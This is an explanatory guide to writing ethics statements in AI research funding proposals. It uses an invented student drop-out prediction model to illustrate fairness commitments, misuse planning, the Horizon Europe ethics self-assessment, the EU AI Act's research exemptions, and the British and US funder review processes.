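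A team generally cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) warns that drop-out models cannot always achieve both equal accuracy and equally reliable scores. The statement should therefore name one measure and give the reason for choosing it. Here the model exists to offer help, so the most serious failure is to miss a student who needs it. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems for students, also describes a missed student as the more insidious error, although a wrong flag uses up an adviser's time and may stigmatise the student.

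The choice would be different if colleges used the scores to turn people away, because wrong flags would then do the most damage. Denisa Gándara, an education researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, and colleagues tested models that predict degree completion. The models wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black students and 21% of Latinx students, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Algorithmic Bias Continues to Impact Minoritized Students*. The researchers explain in Brookings' *Using AI to Predict Student Success in Higher Education* that a model can overgeneralise from a group's past results and overlook differences within the group. They add that models can be similarly biased by family income, gender or rural background. The drop-out team should publish both kinds of error, even if its commitment concerns only one.

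It could then replace the weak sentence with this:

> By 30 June of the project's second year, and before we license the model, we will test it on students who enrolled after those in our training data. Among students who left, we will compare the share of first-generation students the model flagged with the share of other students it flagged. If the shares differ by more than five percentage points, we will not license the model, and we will publish the gap.

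This commitment contains a measure, a threshold, a date and a consequence. The invented model would fail, since its gap is 24 points. To pass without finding fewer of the other students, it would need to find 54% of the first-generation students who will leave, which is 648 students, or 228 more than before. If the extra flags were right 40% of the time, the model would have to flag another 570 students, 342 of them wrongly. Even 40% is optimistic, because a model usually flags the clearest cases first. Advisers would have more students to contact, so the commitment affects the budget. The team could instead keep the total at 4,000 by flagging fewer of the other students, but it would then miss more of them.

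The threshold also has to suit the sample size. With 1,200 and 2,000 leavers in the two groups, chance could move the measured gap by about 3.5 points in either direction. At a college a tenth of the size, the margin would be about 11 points, so a five-point threshold would fall well within it. The team could combine several years of records or state the margin of error next to the result.

The statement must also define "left". Some students have neither graduated nor dropped out when the researchers count them, because they are still enrolled. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) reports tests on a drop-out dataset with all three outcomes. The disparity between groups was around 5% when the outcomes were reduced to yes or no, but 14.45% when all three were kept. A team could therefore pass its own test only because of how it counted the students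 who were still enrolled.

Training the people who use the scores can also help. In AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, Gándara recommends teaching them about possible bias so that they can put a prediction in context. This training should be in addition to the test, because an adviser who knows about bias still cannot help a student who is missing from the list.

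### Planning for misuse

A fairness test can detect a gap between groups, which is a mistake that shows up in the data, but it cannot detect misuse. If a college uses a model to reject applicants with high scores, the model is already doing what the college wants, and a more accurate model would serve that purpose better. The team therefore has to plan for people who intend the harm or do not mind causing it.

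A proposal for an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic showed the ESR how little help was available. Using the examples in Stanford's form, the researchers realised that somebody could use the tool to find and develop poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged stronger measures, because the tool would attract malicious users, who are unlikely to care about its proper uses. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily went back to the ESR for advice.

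Researchers had reason to worry about misuse of their technology. Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) reports that in 2022, other researchers showed they could use a drug-discovery AI to generate more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. *The Perils of Machine Learning in Designing New Chemicals and Materials* (Shankar and Zare, 2022) called for action against this kind of misuse. David Magnus of the ESR recalls that researchers were asking how to prevent misuse but "had no idea of what to do".

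In *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence*, Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues (2024), a group that includes ESR members, propose that biomedical researchers work through the following steps. The examples for the toxicity tool are invented.

1. Look for ethical guidelines and regulations that the team can adapt. The toxicity team might begin with the rules on chemical weapons.
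2. Try off-the-shelf AI safeguards, such as software that screens users' requests.
3. Build safeguards into the tool itself. The model might return no result for compounds that resemble known nerve agents.
4. If harmful misuse is still possible and the risks outweigh the benefits, consider another way of answering the research question. A model that covers only food additives might be enough.
5. If the risks remain too great, consider a different research question.

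The order is sensible because a team tries the least disruptive measures before it considers giving up the project. Trotsyuk and colleagues apply the steps to drug and chemical discovery, artificial patient data, and sensors that monitor patients in the background. They also want researchers to keep reviewing the risks as the work goes on.

The main weakness is that researchers judge for themselves whether the risks outweigh the benefits, even though they have a strong interest in continuing the project. The recommended safeguards can also conflict. Stanford HAI lists both restricted access and openness about how a model works and what data went into it, but a detailed account of a toxicity model could help someone rebuild it. In the statement, the team has to specify which details it will publish and which it will withhold.

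Safeguards can also fail after release. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, point out that if developers leave dangerous data out of a model's training, others can add it back by training the model further. Screening requests works only while developers control access to the model, and they cannot recall its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) after publishing them. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse.

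They therefore recommend reviewing the riskiest biological models before anyone builds them. This is feasible because many such models have a narrow purpose, which the developers know from the start. They also suggest "if-then" commitments, which are useful in any ethics statement. In these, a team decides in advance what it will do if a test gives a worrying result. For example, if a model predicts viable, high-fitness variants of viruses that were not in its training data, the developers will give access only to approved users. As a last resort, a review could recommend not building the model.

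Hanke and colleagues acknowledge several problems with this approach. Experts disagree about which dangers a developer could reasonably anticipate, and a lead researcher may keep quiet about a risk to avoid delays or the loss of the grant. Slow or inconsistent reviews might push the work to places with weaker oversight. Hanke and colleagues also call for rigorous studies of whether the safeguards reduce risk.

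A team that promises controlled access should plan for the years after the grant. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a system in which a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request for sensitive data and code. The system sorts the material into tiers by hazard and requires approved users to sign agreements before they receive it. It also allows for lifting restrictions when the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if the current one closes. A university team may not need anything so elaborate, but a promise to review requests means little if the only reviewer leaves when the funding ends.

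The drop-out team has a smaller problem, and can solve much of it through design. Leaving out the application file already makes the model useless for admissions. The software could also delete each student's score at the end of the first year, so that no scores remain to be sold to lenders.

### Common faults

A weak statement can cost a team its grant. Reviewers for the UK's Economic and Social Research Council may reject a proposal, or attach conditions to the money, if its ethics statement does not deal adequately with the issues, according to UKRI's *Ethics statement examples*. Most faults are visible on the page:

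- The team has argued a risk away. "Unlikely" or "minimal" appears where the mitigation should be.
- Nobody in particular gets hurt. The statement mentions "ethical concerns" or "possible misuse" but no college, employer or group of students.
- The promise is impossible to check. It depends on verbs such as "strive" and "consider", and contains no number or date.
- A test has no consequence. The team will "monitor for bias", but there is no sentence about what it will do if it finds some.
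- The principle never reaches the design. If the team deleted the ethics statement, the methods and budget in the proposal would stay exactly the same.
- The risks belong to the institutional board. Most of the page is about consent forms, secure storage or payments to participants.
- Every safeguard depends on the team staying in control. There is a licence or a set of terms of use, and nothing about a company that copies the method.
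- The text would fit any project. Replacing "students" with "patients" would leave it just as true.

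## Answering the European Union's ethics questions

If the drop-out team applied to Horizon Europe, it would have to write more than Stanford's single page, and much of the text would cover matters that Stanford leaves to the institutional ethics board. The European Union (EU) asks about participants, personal data, the law and society in one ethics self-assessment, a table of yes/no questions with a written explanation. If the EU funds the proposal, the self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement.

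The same regulation covers the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers and their teams within Horizon Europe. ERC calls have a separate work programme, according to the European Commission's *General Annexes* (2026), so applicants should check their own call documents for differences. The ERC also limits how its reviewers may use AI (ERC, 2026).

### The table and the written part

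The ethics issues table has nine categories. Most AI projects need only a few, usually humans, personal data and artificial intelligence, and sometimes non-EU countries. The others include animals, human cells, and environment, health and safety. Misuse of results can arise in any of the nine. For each question, applicants tick yes or no and give the page of the main project description, called Part B, where reviewers can find the details.

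Applicants who answer yes to any of the questions must also complete the written part, which has two sections. In one, they describe the ethical side of the project's objectives, methods and likely impact, including what could go wrong and what they will do about it. In the other, they explain how they will comply with ethical principles and the law. As of April 2026, each section holds up to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026). Applicants who need more space can add an annex to Part B. It makes sense to keep the risks and promises in the two sections and use the annex for supporting material, such as draft consent forms.

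The form has only one short question about AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a European Society of Endocrinology page for applicants, the question asks whether the activity involves developing, deploying or using AI, and applicants who answer yes must explain any concerns about human rights and values. Teams that only use somebody else's AI must also answer yes, because the way people use a system can change its ethical character.

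The European Commission's official guide, *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), contains the detailed questions. The table below shows them with answers for the drop-out project.

| Question in the guide | What applicants must explain | The drop-out team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the project develop, deploy or use AI? | How people will learn that they are dealing with AI, what its limits are and how it reaches its results | Yes. Every first-year student gets a notice in September |
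| Could the system stigmatise people or discriminate against them? | What the team will do to prevent this | Yes. The team repeats the fairness commitment from its one-page statement, with the five-point limit |
| Does it interact with, replace or influence human decisions? | How people will keep meaningful control, and how those affected will learn about the AI's role | Yes. An adviser decides whether to contact a student |
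| Could it harm society or the environment, through its intended use or a plausible alternative use? | Why the project needs this technology, and how the team will reduce the risks during research, deployment and afterwards | Yes. Colleges could reject applicants, so the model uses only data that colleges collect after students enrol |
| Does it raise other issues, such as deceptive or addictive AI? | How the team will deal with them | No |

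For the question about human decisions, the team might write:

> Our software will use attendance and coursework marks from the first term to give advisers a list of first-year students who may leave. An adviser will read each student's record before deciding whether to write, and may ignore the list. The software will not contact anyone. In September we will tell all first-year students that a model will score them, which information it uses and how often it was wrong in our tests. Any student can ask an adviser to explain their score or take them off the list.

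The team could take its answer on social harm almost unchanged from its one-page statement, but it would have to write the other answers separately. At Stanford, a statement that is mostly about consent forms and secure storage misses the point, but the EU expects applicants to cover both. The EU self-assessment concerns what this project will do and which laws apply to it, and does not ask for a principle that others in the field could adopt.

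### Personal data in the drop-out project

The personal data questions would probably take the team longer than the AI questions. The team keeps a key that links codes to names, so its records are pseudonymised, not anonymised, and the European Commission treats them as personal data. The model also profiles students, so the team must explain how it will tell them about the profiling and its possible consequences and protect their rights. Because the records already exist, the team has to name their source and show that it needs each kind of information.

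Testing a model for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity, which is a special category of personal data. A team that collects it must justify doing so and explain why anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough. A team that leaves ethnicity out to avoid the question cannot find out whether its model misses more students from one ethnic group, and the guide warns teams never to use data minimisation to hide bias. A team with a good reason to test for ethnic bias should answer yes when asked whether it collects such data, and justify collecting it.

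The guide also allows applicants who cannot yet identify the risks of an AI system to describe how they will look for them later. The description has to be specific, so "We will assess risks as they arise" is not enough.

### Why misuse appears twice

Applicants may have to describe possible misuse in two places. The security issues table covers work that could help criminals or terrorists, or contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ethics self-assessment covers other unethical uses, such as surveillance that restricts civil liberties or profiling that exposes a group to discrimination. Fernandez-Ranada (2026) confirms in the Commission presentation *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* that a separate security screening handles the first kind of misuse.

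The questions are split this way because the two reviews have different purposes. The security table is used to flag projects that may fall under security rules or need classified handling. Those rules can keep instructions for making a weapon from spreading, but they do little to protect a student whose college sells risk scores to a lender. That problem needs safeguards in the project's design, which ethics experts examine.

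The toxicity-prediction tool that came to the Stanford panel would belong mainly in the security table, since somebody could use it to find poisons. Applicants for the drop-out project would answer no there and describe the lenders and colleges in their ethics self-assessment. Some projects need both. For example, a system that tracks crowds from drone footage could help an attacker choose a target and help a government identify protesters, so applicants should describe the attacker in the security table and the government in the self-assessment.

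### Ethics by design

The guide recommends "ethics by design" for AI projects, which means treating ethical principles as requirements for the system from the start, alongside speed or accuracy. Dainow and Brey (2021), in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, set out the method for the Commission. They start from six principles: respect for human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. They then divide AI development into six phases, each with its own ethical tasks. For the drop-out team, the work might look like this:

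1. Objectives. The team checks whether the purpose itself is acceptable. Finding students who need help probably is. Dainow and Brey say that a project should not go ahead if its aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles.
2. Requirements. The team decides that advisers must be able to see why the model flagged a student. It may have to give up some deep learning methods, which can be hard to explain.
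3. High-level design. The software keeps a record of who opened each score. The team also checks that its error logs do not contain students' names.
4. Data collection and preparation. The team compares its records with the current student body and documents how it corrected any gaps.
5. Detailed development. The team looks for bias in the algorithm. Fernandez-Ranada suggests counterfactual evaluation, in which the team might change one detail, such as part-time to full-time study, and see whether the score changes.
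6. Testing. The team measures how many leavers the model finds in each group, and asks students and advisers what it missed.

Teams do not have to follow the phases in this order, and many will return to earlier ones. How much a team has to do depends on what the system is for. Dainow and Brey contrast a system that approves personal loans, which must be able to explain each decision, with one that manages appointments, where transparency matters less. The drop-out model is closer to the loan system, because a flag is a judgement about a particular person.

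The method is optional for Horizon Europe applicants, although Dainow and Brey write "MUST" in capitals throughout. However, the official guide separately requires much of the same content, whichever method applicants use. In their proposals, they have to evaluate possible harm to individuals, society and the environment, and describe how they will avoid bias in the data and the algorithm.

Ethics by design works best when its tasks appear in the budget and timetable. Dainow and Brey recommend a plan that names who will carry out each ethical task and who will check it. In the drop-out proposal, the plan could include two weeks of a data scientist's time for the fairness test and a paid meeting with students before the design is final. If a team writes only "we will follow ethics by design", nobody can check whether it has done so.

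### The AI Act's research exemptions

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Two exemptions in Article 2 matter to researchers. Paragraph 6 exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Paragraph 8 exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

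The drop-out project would probably fall within the exemptions at first but not later. Training a model on old records is ordinary research under paragraph 8, and asking advisers to rate scores for past students most likely is too. Once advisers contact current students because of the scores, the team is testing the system in real-world conditions, and paragraph 8 no longer covers the work. Paragraph 6 would not help much either, because the team hopes to license the model to other colleges and so has a purpose beyond science.

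Once a model is no longer exempt, its use determines whether heavy duties apply. A college that used the model for admissions would be running a high-risk system, because the Act lists systems that determine who gets into an educational institution as high-risk. A model that suggests who might want tutoring is harder to classify. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). A three-year project that started in 2027 would release its model after that date, so the team should plan for its customers' duties as well as its own.

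A project that is exempt from the Act still needs ethics review. Under the Act's recital on research, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, all research should follow "recognised ethical and professional standards" and EU law. The drop-out team would still answer yes to the AI question, and data protection law would still apply to the student records. In the compliance section, the team should state which exemption it relies on, which part of the project the exemption covers, and what event would end it, in this case the first message to a student.

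Organisations have asked the Commission for clearer guidance on using the research exemptions, according to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website on digital public services. The official ethics guide dates from July 2021 and refers only to the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, yet Fernandez-Ranada was still presenting it as the current version in March 2026. By contrast, Eureka's *How to perform your Ethics Self-Assessment* (2026), written for an EU co-funded programme for small companies, added material on the Act in 2023 and 2025, according to its history of changes. The law is also still changing. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026), a post from an EU-funded research project, reports new rules from 2 December 2026. Applicants should therefore check any paragraph on the Act that they copy from an older proposal.

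### The 2026 advice on fundamental rights

Fernandez-Ranada's March 2026 presentation had a slide on artificial intelligence that read only "Coming up". The slide probably referred to a note that the Commission's research ethics team published in May. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) explains how applicants and reviewers can assess a project's effects on the rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, education and equal treatment. Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar in Turin, had already worked on a template for such assessments in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

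The method gives each right its own rating of low, medium, high or very high. Rijo explains that the rating depends on how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how many people are at risk and how hard the damage would be to undo. The team does not turn the ratings into numbers or average them.

Suppose the drop-out project's team rates the risk to data protection as low, because it deletes the scores after a year, and the risk of discrimination as high, because the invented model misses so many first-generation leavers. Averaging the two might give a medium rating, which would make the project look tolerable. With separate ratings, good data protection cannot compensate for discrimination, and the team has to fix the problem.

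Many applicants will already have done a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk processing of personal data. In principle it should consider other rights too, but Mantelero, as quoted by Rijo, writes that in practice "attention paid to fundamental rights other than data protection is limited". The drop-out team could show that it stores every record securely and still not have considered whether a flag changes how a teacher treats a student.

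The note is not official guidance and creates no obligations, but Rijo reports that under its checklist, reviewers should ask for a rights assessment if a proposal lacks one. Leaving the assessment out breaks no rule, but the team may have to write one later while its grant is on hold. The note is not a reliable source for dates, because Mantelero consulted its web sources in early 2024 and it does not cover the 2026 changes to the Act's timetable.

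The method also assumes that applicants can judge risks to rights. Many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce such risks systematically, according to a press release from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which interviewed providers, users and experts. Mantelero's worked case study may help such applicants more than the list of rights.

The Commission also updated its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) in October. These cover researchers' own use of generative AI, such as chatbots, and are separate from a project's ethics review.

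### Screening and assessment

After the deadline, scientific evaluators rank the proposals. Ethics experts then screen those on the main list for funding and the reserve list. They don't screen the others, so many applicants write self-assessments that no ethics expert reads. The experts look at the whole proposal, including Part B and the researchers' CVs, so they can catch an issue even if the applicant answered no to the question about it.

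Proposals with "serious or complex" issues go on to an ethics assessment by at least four outside experts, one of whom acts as rapporteur. They work through the full table again and write requirements for anything the applicants have not dealt with properly. The applicants receive the result in an ethics summary report. The possible results, which Fernandez-Ranada and the University of Ljubljana describe in slightly different terms, are these:

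| Stage | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Clearance | The experts find no issues, or find some that the team can handle under existing law. They add no requirements |
| Screening | Conditional clearance | The team must, for example, appoint an independent ethics adviser |
| Screening | Ethics assessment | The issues are serious or complex |
| Assessment | Clearance | The experts add no requirements |
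| Assessment | Conditional clearance | At least one requirement goes into the grant agreement |
| Assessment | Request for more information | The team supplies details that it can easily gather |
| Assessment | Second assessment | In exceptional cases, the experts cannot write a suitable list of requirements |
| Second assessment | No clearance | The Commission cannot fund the project |

At either stage, the experts can also order an ethics check or review for later in the project.

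Several common methods in AI research can count as serious. Fernandez-Ranada's examples include profiling, systematic monitoring, and intrusive data processing such as data mining, web crawling, social network analysis and location tracking. Another example is deception that may harm participants. The Zurich experiment on Reddit, which profiled members and lied to them, would have matched the examples of both profiling and deception. In the United States, by contrast, the Common Rule exempts much research on public posts. Fernandez-Ranada also tells researchers to read a platform's terms and to check whether the data are really public, since a forum that requires a password may not be.

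These are examples, and a project that uses web crawling will not necessarily go to an assessment. Only proposals involving human embryos or embryonic stem cells go automatically. But the drop-out team should expect an assessment because it profiles students, some of whom may be vulnerable. It can prepare by drafting the rights assessment, finding out when its ethics committee meets and arranging for an independent adviser.

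Under a conditional clearance, the experts' requirements become deliverables, which the team must submit by an agreed date. For the drop-out project, one might be the ethics committee's approval, due before the first message to students. Another might be a rights assessment covering the years after the model's release. The self-assessment also becomes part of the grant agreement, so the team's own five-point fairness threshold could become a contractual duty that the Commission can check.

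This makes a good commitment more valuable, but it may also discourage applicants from making one. A team that promises to "monitor for bias" takes on less legal risk than one that specifies a number and a date. Reviewers can counter this by adding a requirement wherever the wording is vague, so that a vague promise creates more work for the team than a precise one.

### After the award

The team remains responsible for ethics throughout the project, including for work it subcontracts. It has to keep its approvals on file and tell the Commission about any substantial new issue. If the drop-out team decided halfway through to add students' library visits to its model, it would need to check whether its approvals still applied and might need new ones. The institution that signs the grant agreement stays responsible when a researcher leaves, as the lead researcher in the Zurich experiment did.

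The University of Ljubljana distinguishes three kinds of help for teams by how independent they are. An ethics mentor can be a colleague, usually works unpaid and does not report to the Commission. An ethics adviser must come from outside the institution, have no conflict of interest and report to the Commission. An advisory board does the same job for projects that span too many fields for one person. The grant can pay for an adviser or a board, so the team should include the cost in the proposal. The drop-out team might choose an adviser who knows both data protection and student support.

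The Commission can itself follow up through ethics checks, reviews and audits. In an ethics check, a project officer or ethics officer examines the team's documents, sometimes with outside experts. An ethics review goes deeper. It is done by a panel of independent experts, who may invite the researchers to discuss the issues and can visit the institution. The Commission can order an audit if it finds a substantial breach of ethics principles, research integrity or the law. If a project has broken the rules, the Commission can amend the grant agreement and, in severe cases, reduce or end the grant.

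### Criticism and missing figures

Before Horizon Europe's AI calls, SHERPA, an EU-funded project on AI and human rights, warned that the EU could fund AI projects that damaged ethics and human rights. It asked the Commission to include AI in the ethics self-assessment and to train researchers in ethics by design. The Commission adopted much of this. AI became its own category in Horizon Europe, and Dainow and Brey based their method partly on SHERPA's results. Karatzas (2022) explained in a Commission presentation that, in the early years, scientific evaluators also judged whether an AI system was technically robust, and the ethics experts took their view into account.

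More recent criticism comes from inside the procedure. Mantelero observes that the traditional EU ethics review does not focus specifically on fundamental rights. The Commission has so far responded with the May note, which applicants are free to ignore. In it, the Commission also accepts that experts may assess very similar projects differently. Some variation is reasonable, because a drop-out model at a university with good advisers differs from the same model at a university without any. But applicants cannot easily tell whether different assessments result from differences between the projects or between the panels.

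Fernandez-Ranada's presentation covers every stage and outcome of the scheme but has no counts of proposals that experts flagged, sent to assessment or refused, which would help to settle how strict the scheme is. Refusals are probably rare, since one requires a second assessment, which Fernandez-Ranada describes as exceptional. A low number of refusals would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the requirements repair bad projects, that applicants avoid proposing them, or that panels are reluctant to refuse a proposal that scientific evaluators have already ranked highly.

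## What funders in other countries ask for

Horizon Europe's ethics experts read a proposal after scientific evaluators have ranked it. In recent British calls for AI research, the same reviewers have judged the science and the applicants' answers about ethics together. Canada's federal funders withhold the money until a project has ethics approval.

### The question on British application forms

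UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) brings together the country's seven research councils. Its application form has a section on ethics and "responsible research and innovation", which roughly means anticipating how a project could affect society and planning for it. Applicants must describe the ethical issues their work raises or, if they think it raises none, explain why.

UKRI's *Applicant-led opportunities in the Funding Service*, last updated in September 2026, lists what assessors look for. Applicants should cover the ethics of both their topic and their methods. They should also explain the wider implications of the research, how they will limit harm such as misuse or accidents, and how they will manage these issues until the project ends. A British applicant therefore writes about participants and society in one answer, whereas Stanford separates the two.

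UKRI also asks separately how someone could misuse the research, including its tools and results, and what the team will do about it. UKRI's example is research on a disease or a toxin, so an AI team has to work out what misuse would look like in its own field. UKRI made structured ethics questions mandatory for new research and fellowship calls from May 2026. The questions on human participants concern health research, so the drop-out team would probably mark them as irrelevant and discuss its students in the main answer.

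In its 2026 AI calls, UKRI adds a request about data. Applicants cover consent, confidentiality, anonymisation and security, and name any formal information standards they will follow. The drop-out team might write:

> We will train our model on 40,000 past student records without names. Our university's ethics committee will review the trial with current students before it starts. A message could discourage a student, so an adviser will decide whether to write and what to say. After the project, a college could use our method to reject applicants. We therefore leave out application files, and we will publish the model's error rates for first-generation students. We will deposit a less detailed, anonymised version of the records in an archive that checks who is asking for them. The whole team will review these risks every six months.

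The sentence about the archive is there because UKRI wants strategies that allow the data to be reused later. This conflicts with the usual advice to delete personal data early. A team that promises only to destroy all its data has addressed data protection but not reuse.

### Who reads the answer

UKRI chose very different reviewers for two of its 2026 AI calls. One, *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, offers up to £10 million for research on making AI systems explainable. Its applicants review each other's proposals, and UKRI ranks each application using up to eight of these reviews, without a panel. Ethics is one of five assessment areas, alongside the vision and approach, the team, the costs, and the balance of risk and reward.

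UKRI adopted this system, called distributed peer review, partly to take pressure off its regular reviewers. It may also help with ethics, since eight people from different fields are more likely than two to notice a risk. But each team nominates one or two of its own members as reviewers. These reviewers should be able to write a good review but don't have to know anything about ethics.

The bigger loss is that applicants cannot discuss their proposals with reviewers. UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026), the rules for another call that uses distributed peer review, tells reviewers not to ask questions, because applicants cannot respond. If a question comes from a weakness in the proposal, the reviewer should state the weakness. At Stanford, the panel's question about teachers led the AI tutor team to improve its design. Under UKRI's rules, the same point would count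 against the proposal, and the team could use it only in its next application.

Reviewers in that call give each application a single score from 1 to 6, so ethics has no score of its own. A 6 requires an application to meet all the criteria exceptionally well, but a 3, or "good", requires it to meet only most of them acceptably. A proposal with excellent science and a thin ethics answer could therefore beat one that is sound throughout, depending on how much weight each reviewer gives to ethics. Each review has a subheading for every area, so applicants learn what the reviewers thought of each one.

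UKRI uses a more traditional panel for its call on AI and social science data. At least two members assess each application on eight areas, including ethics and data management. The ESRC then expects to choose about four projects, balancing innovation, likely impact, feasibility, themes, geography, and what each project could teach others about using AI. Ethics is not among these final criteria, so a strong ethics answer helps an applicant mainly at the panel stage.

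Ethics is also considered when researchers apply for time on Britain's public AI computing resource, according to the scheme's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*. This means that some projects that need computing power but no grant also have their ethics considered.

This is fairly new for engineers and computer scientists. In June 2023, the *General reviewer guidance* from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) still told reviewers using the old application system that ethics should not normally be an assessment criterion. The council relied on universities to have proper approval processes. A reviewer who spotted a neglected ethical issue was to raise it with the council and leave it out of the assessment. EPSRC is now handling the explainable AI call, in which ethics is one of the five areas.

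The old rule kept reviewers from marking down a proposal because they disliked its subject, and it avoided having two bodies judge the same consent form. But where a university's committee reviewed only research on people, nobody would ask what a new algorithm was for.

### When a weak answer costs the grant

The ESRC is the most explicit of the British councils. Its *Framework for research ethics* commits it to funding only research with an adequate ethics statement. When reviewers disagree with a team's approach, the ESRC rejects the proposal only in cases that cast doubt on the researchers' competence or on whether the project is feasible or valid. Otherwise it attaches conditions to the grant.

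If the drop-out team forgot to explain how students could decline to take part, a conditional grant would probably be enough, because the omission is easy to fix. If the whole model depended on students' counselling records, which the university was unlikely to release, the proposal would have a practical problem as well as an ethical one, and the ESRC could reject it.

The ESRC may also suspend payments and end a grant if an ethics committee demands changes so large that the council can no longer support the project. *Ethics reviews* describes this as likely to be extremely rare, because peer reviewers should already have found such severe problems. That is a lot to expect of peer reviewers, who read the proposal before the committee has seen a detailed plan.

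The Medical Research Council gives its reviewers more specific help. Its *Other considerations when reviewing* notes that many proposals do not include detailed protocols, and advises reviewers to concentrate on obvious problem areas and new issues, such as research without consent and the use of data in ways that the people who provided it may not have expected. Much medical AI is trained on old patient records, so the last issue could arise in a large share of proposals. Reviewers also consider whether anyone could misuse the work and whether the applicants have adequately addressed that risk. They pass their concerns to the board or panel that makes the decision.

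None of these reviewers can approve a study. UKRI gives no formal ethical clearance and leaves detailed scrutiny to the organisation that does the research. Its standard grant terms require a team to secure ethics approval before starting any work that needs it. The ESRC also requires at least a light-touch ethics review for every grant, according to its advice on ethics statements on the UKRI website. An ESRC team reusing public data would therefore need a review, even though an American team doing the same work might be exempt. The team can apply for funding before the review is complete, but its ethics statement must say which review it will seek, how and when.

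### The UK Statistics Authority's self-assessment

British researchers who want to use government data may come across a very different form. The UK Statistics Authority, which is responsible for official statistics, offers a self-assessment that turns ethical judgements into a score. Under its *Guidelines on using the ethics self-assessment process*, researchers rate a project from 1 to 3 on 22 items and justify every rating. The items cover six principles: public good, confidentiality, methods, legal compliance, public views and transparency. Several suit AI projects well, including those on bias, human oversight and new technologies.

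The calculation gives some projects extra weight. Researchers mark whether they will link datasets, use special categories of personal data such as ethnicity, use patients' health records, or study people with legally protected characteristics or at greater risk of disadvantage. The drop-out team would mark at least the last of these, and more if it linked attendance to other records or tested its model for ethnic bias.

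The Authority has tried to stop a low average from hiding a serious problem. Suppose the team gives itself the safest rating on 20 items and the riskiest on two, potential harm and bias. Before any weighting, the average is only about 1.2 out of 3. The form therefore sets a limit for each item and highlights in red any answer that reaches it. For most items the limit is 3, so both of the team's bad ratings would be highlighted. The limit for public good is stricter because the Authority expects researchers to know the benefit before they start. Even the middle answer, that the project has potential benefits that need more exploration, is highlighted.

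The score leads to one of three results:

- Low risk: the project may proceed once the Authority's data ethics team confirms the result.
- Average risk: the researchers discuss with the data ethics team how to reduce the risks before they proceed.
- High risk: the researchers consult the data ethics team, and if they cannot reduce the risks, they should take the project to the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee for a full independent review.

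A project can also go to the committee if one item exceeds its limit, even when the overall score is acceptable. The data ethics team and the researchers discuss whether they can reduce that risk or whether it would benefit from independent scrutiny.

The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee (NSDEC)* (2025) describes a committee with an independent chair and at least five members, both experts and lay people, with no more than four from government. The committee advises by consensus and publishes its minutes, so outsiders can see how it judged a project. It meets only four times a year. A team that missed the meeting on 1 September 2026 had to wait eleven weeks for the next, unless the committee agreed to consider the project by correspondence, which requires at least four members.

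The committee mainly advises the National Statistician, but its terms of reference also allow it to give ethical approval to government and charity researchers who want to use government data. The Authority is not awarding grants here, so a researcher with a bad result risks losing time or access to data. In ADR UK's *Enabling ethically appropriate research*, a member of the panel that oversees accreditation for such data says the tool helps to open up access. The member also advised the centre that runs the tool, though the claim may still be true.

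### The NSF and the question of harm

Merit reviewers at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) also consider the broader impacts statement, which is mainly about benefits. Section 10343 of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act directs the agency to bring ethical, social, safety and security considerations into merit review as well, according to *Contemporary Concerns* (2024), a briefing from UIDP, a membership organisation for universities and companies. The NSF asked the public how to do this and accepted replies until 15 November 2024.

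Stanford's ESR team replied that the NSF could simply widen the statement it already had. The agency's guide for applicants lists examples of benefits to society, and Stanford HAI suggested adding their opposites, such as damage to people's wellbeing or to trust in science. Reviewers would then consider three new questions:

1. Could the project harm society or contribute to harmful outcomes?
2. Does the plan include a way to measure the project's success and evaluate possible harms?
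3. How well qualified is the researcher, team or institution to assess and reduce the effects on society?

The drop-out team could answer the first question with the example of the college that rejects applicants, and the second by describing its fairness test. The third is harder because it may call for a colleague who studies student support, and a small college may not have one. The question could therefore favour universities that already have an ethics centre, unless reviewers accept outside advisers.

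Such questions might bring up harms like those in the records of the ESR, whose staff classify the risks in every proposal and in the panel's comments on it. Bias came up in 80% of the projects from Stanford's AI institute, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%. These figures show what applicants and panellists worried about, and nobody knows how many of the harms would have happened.

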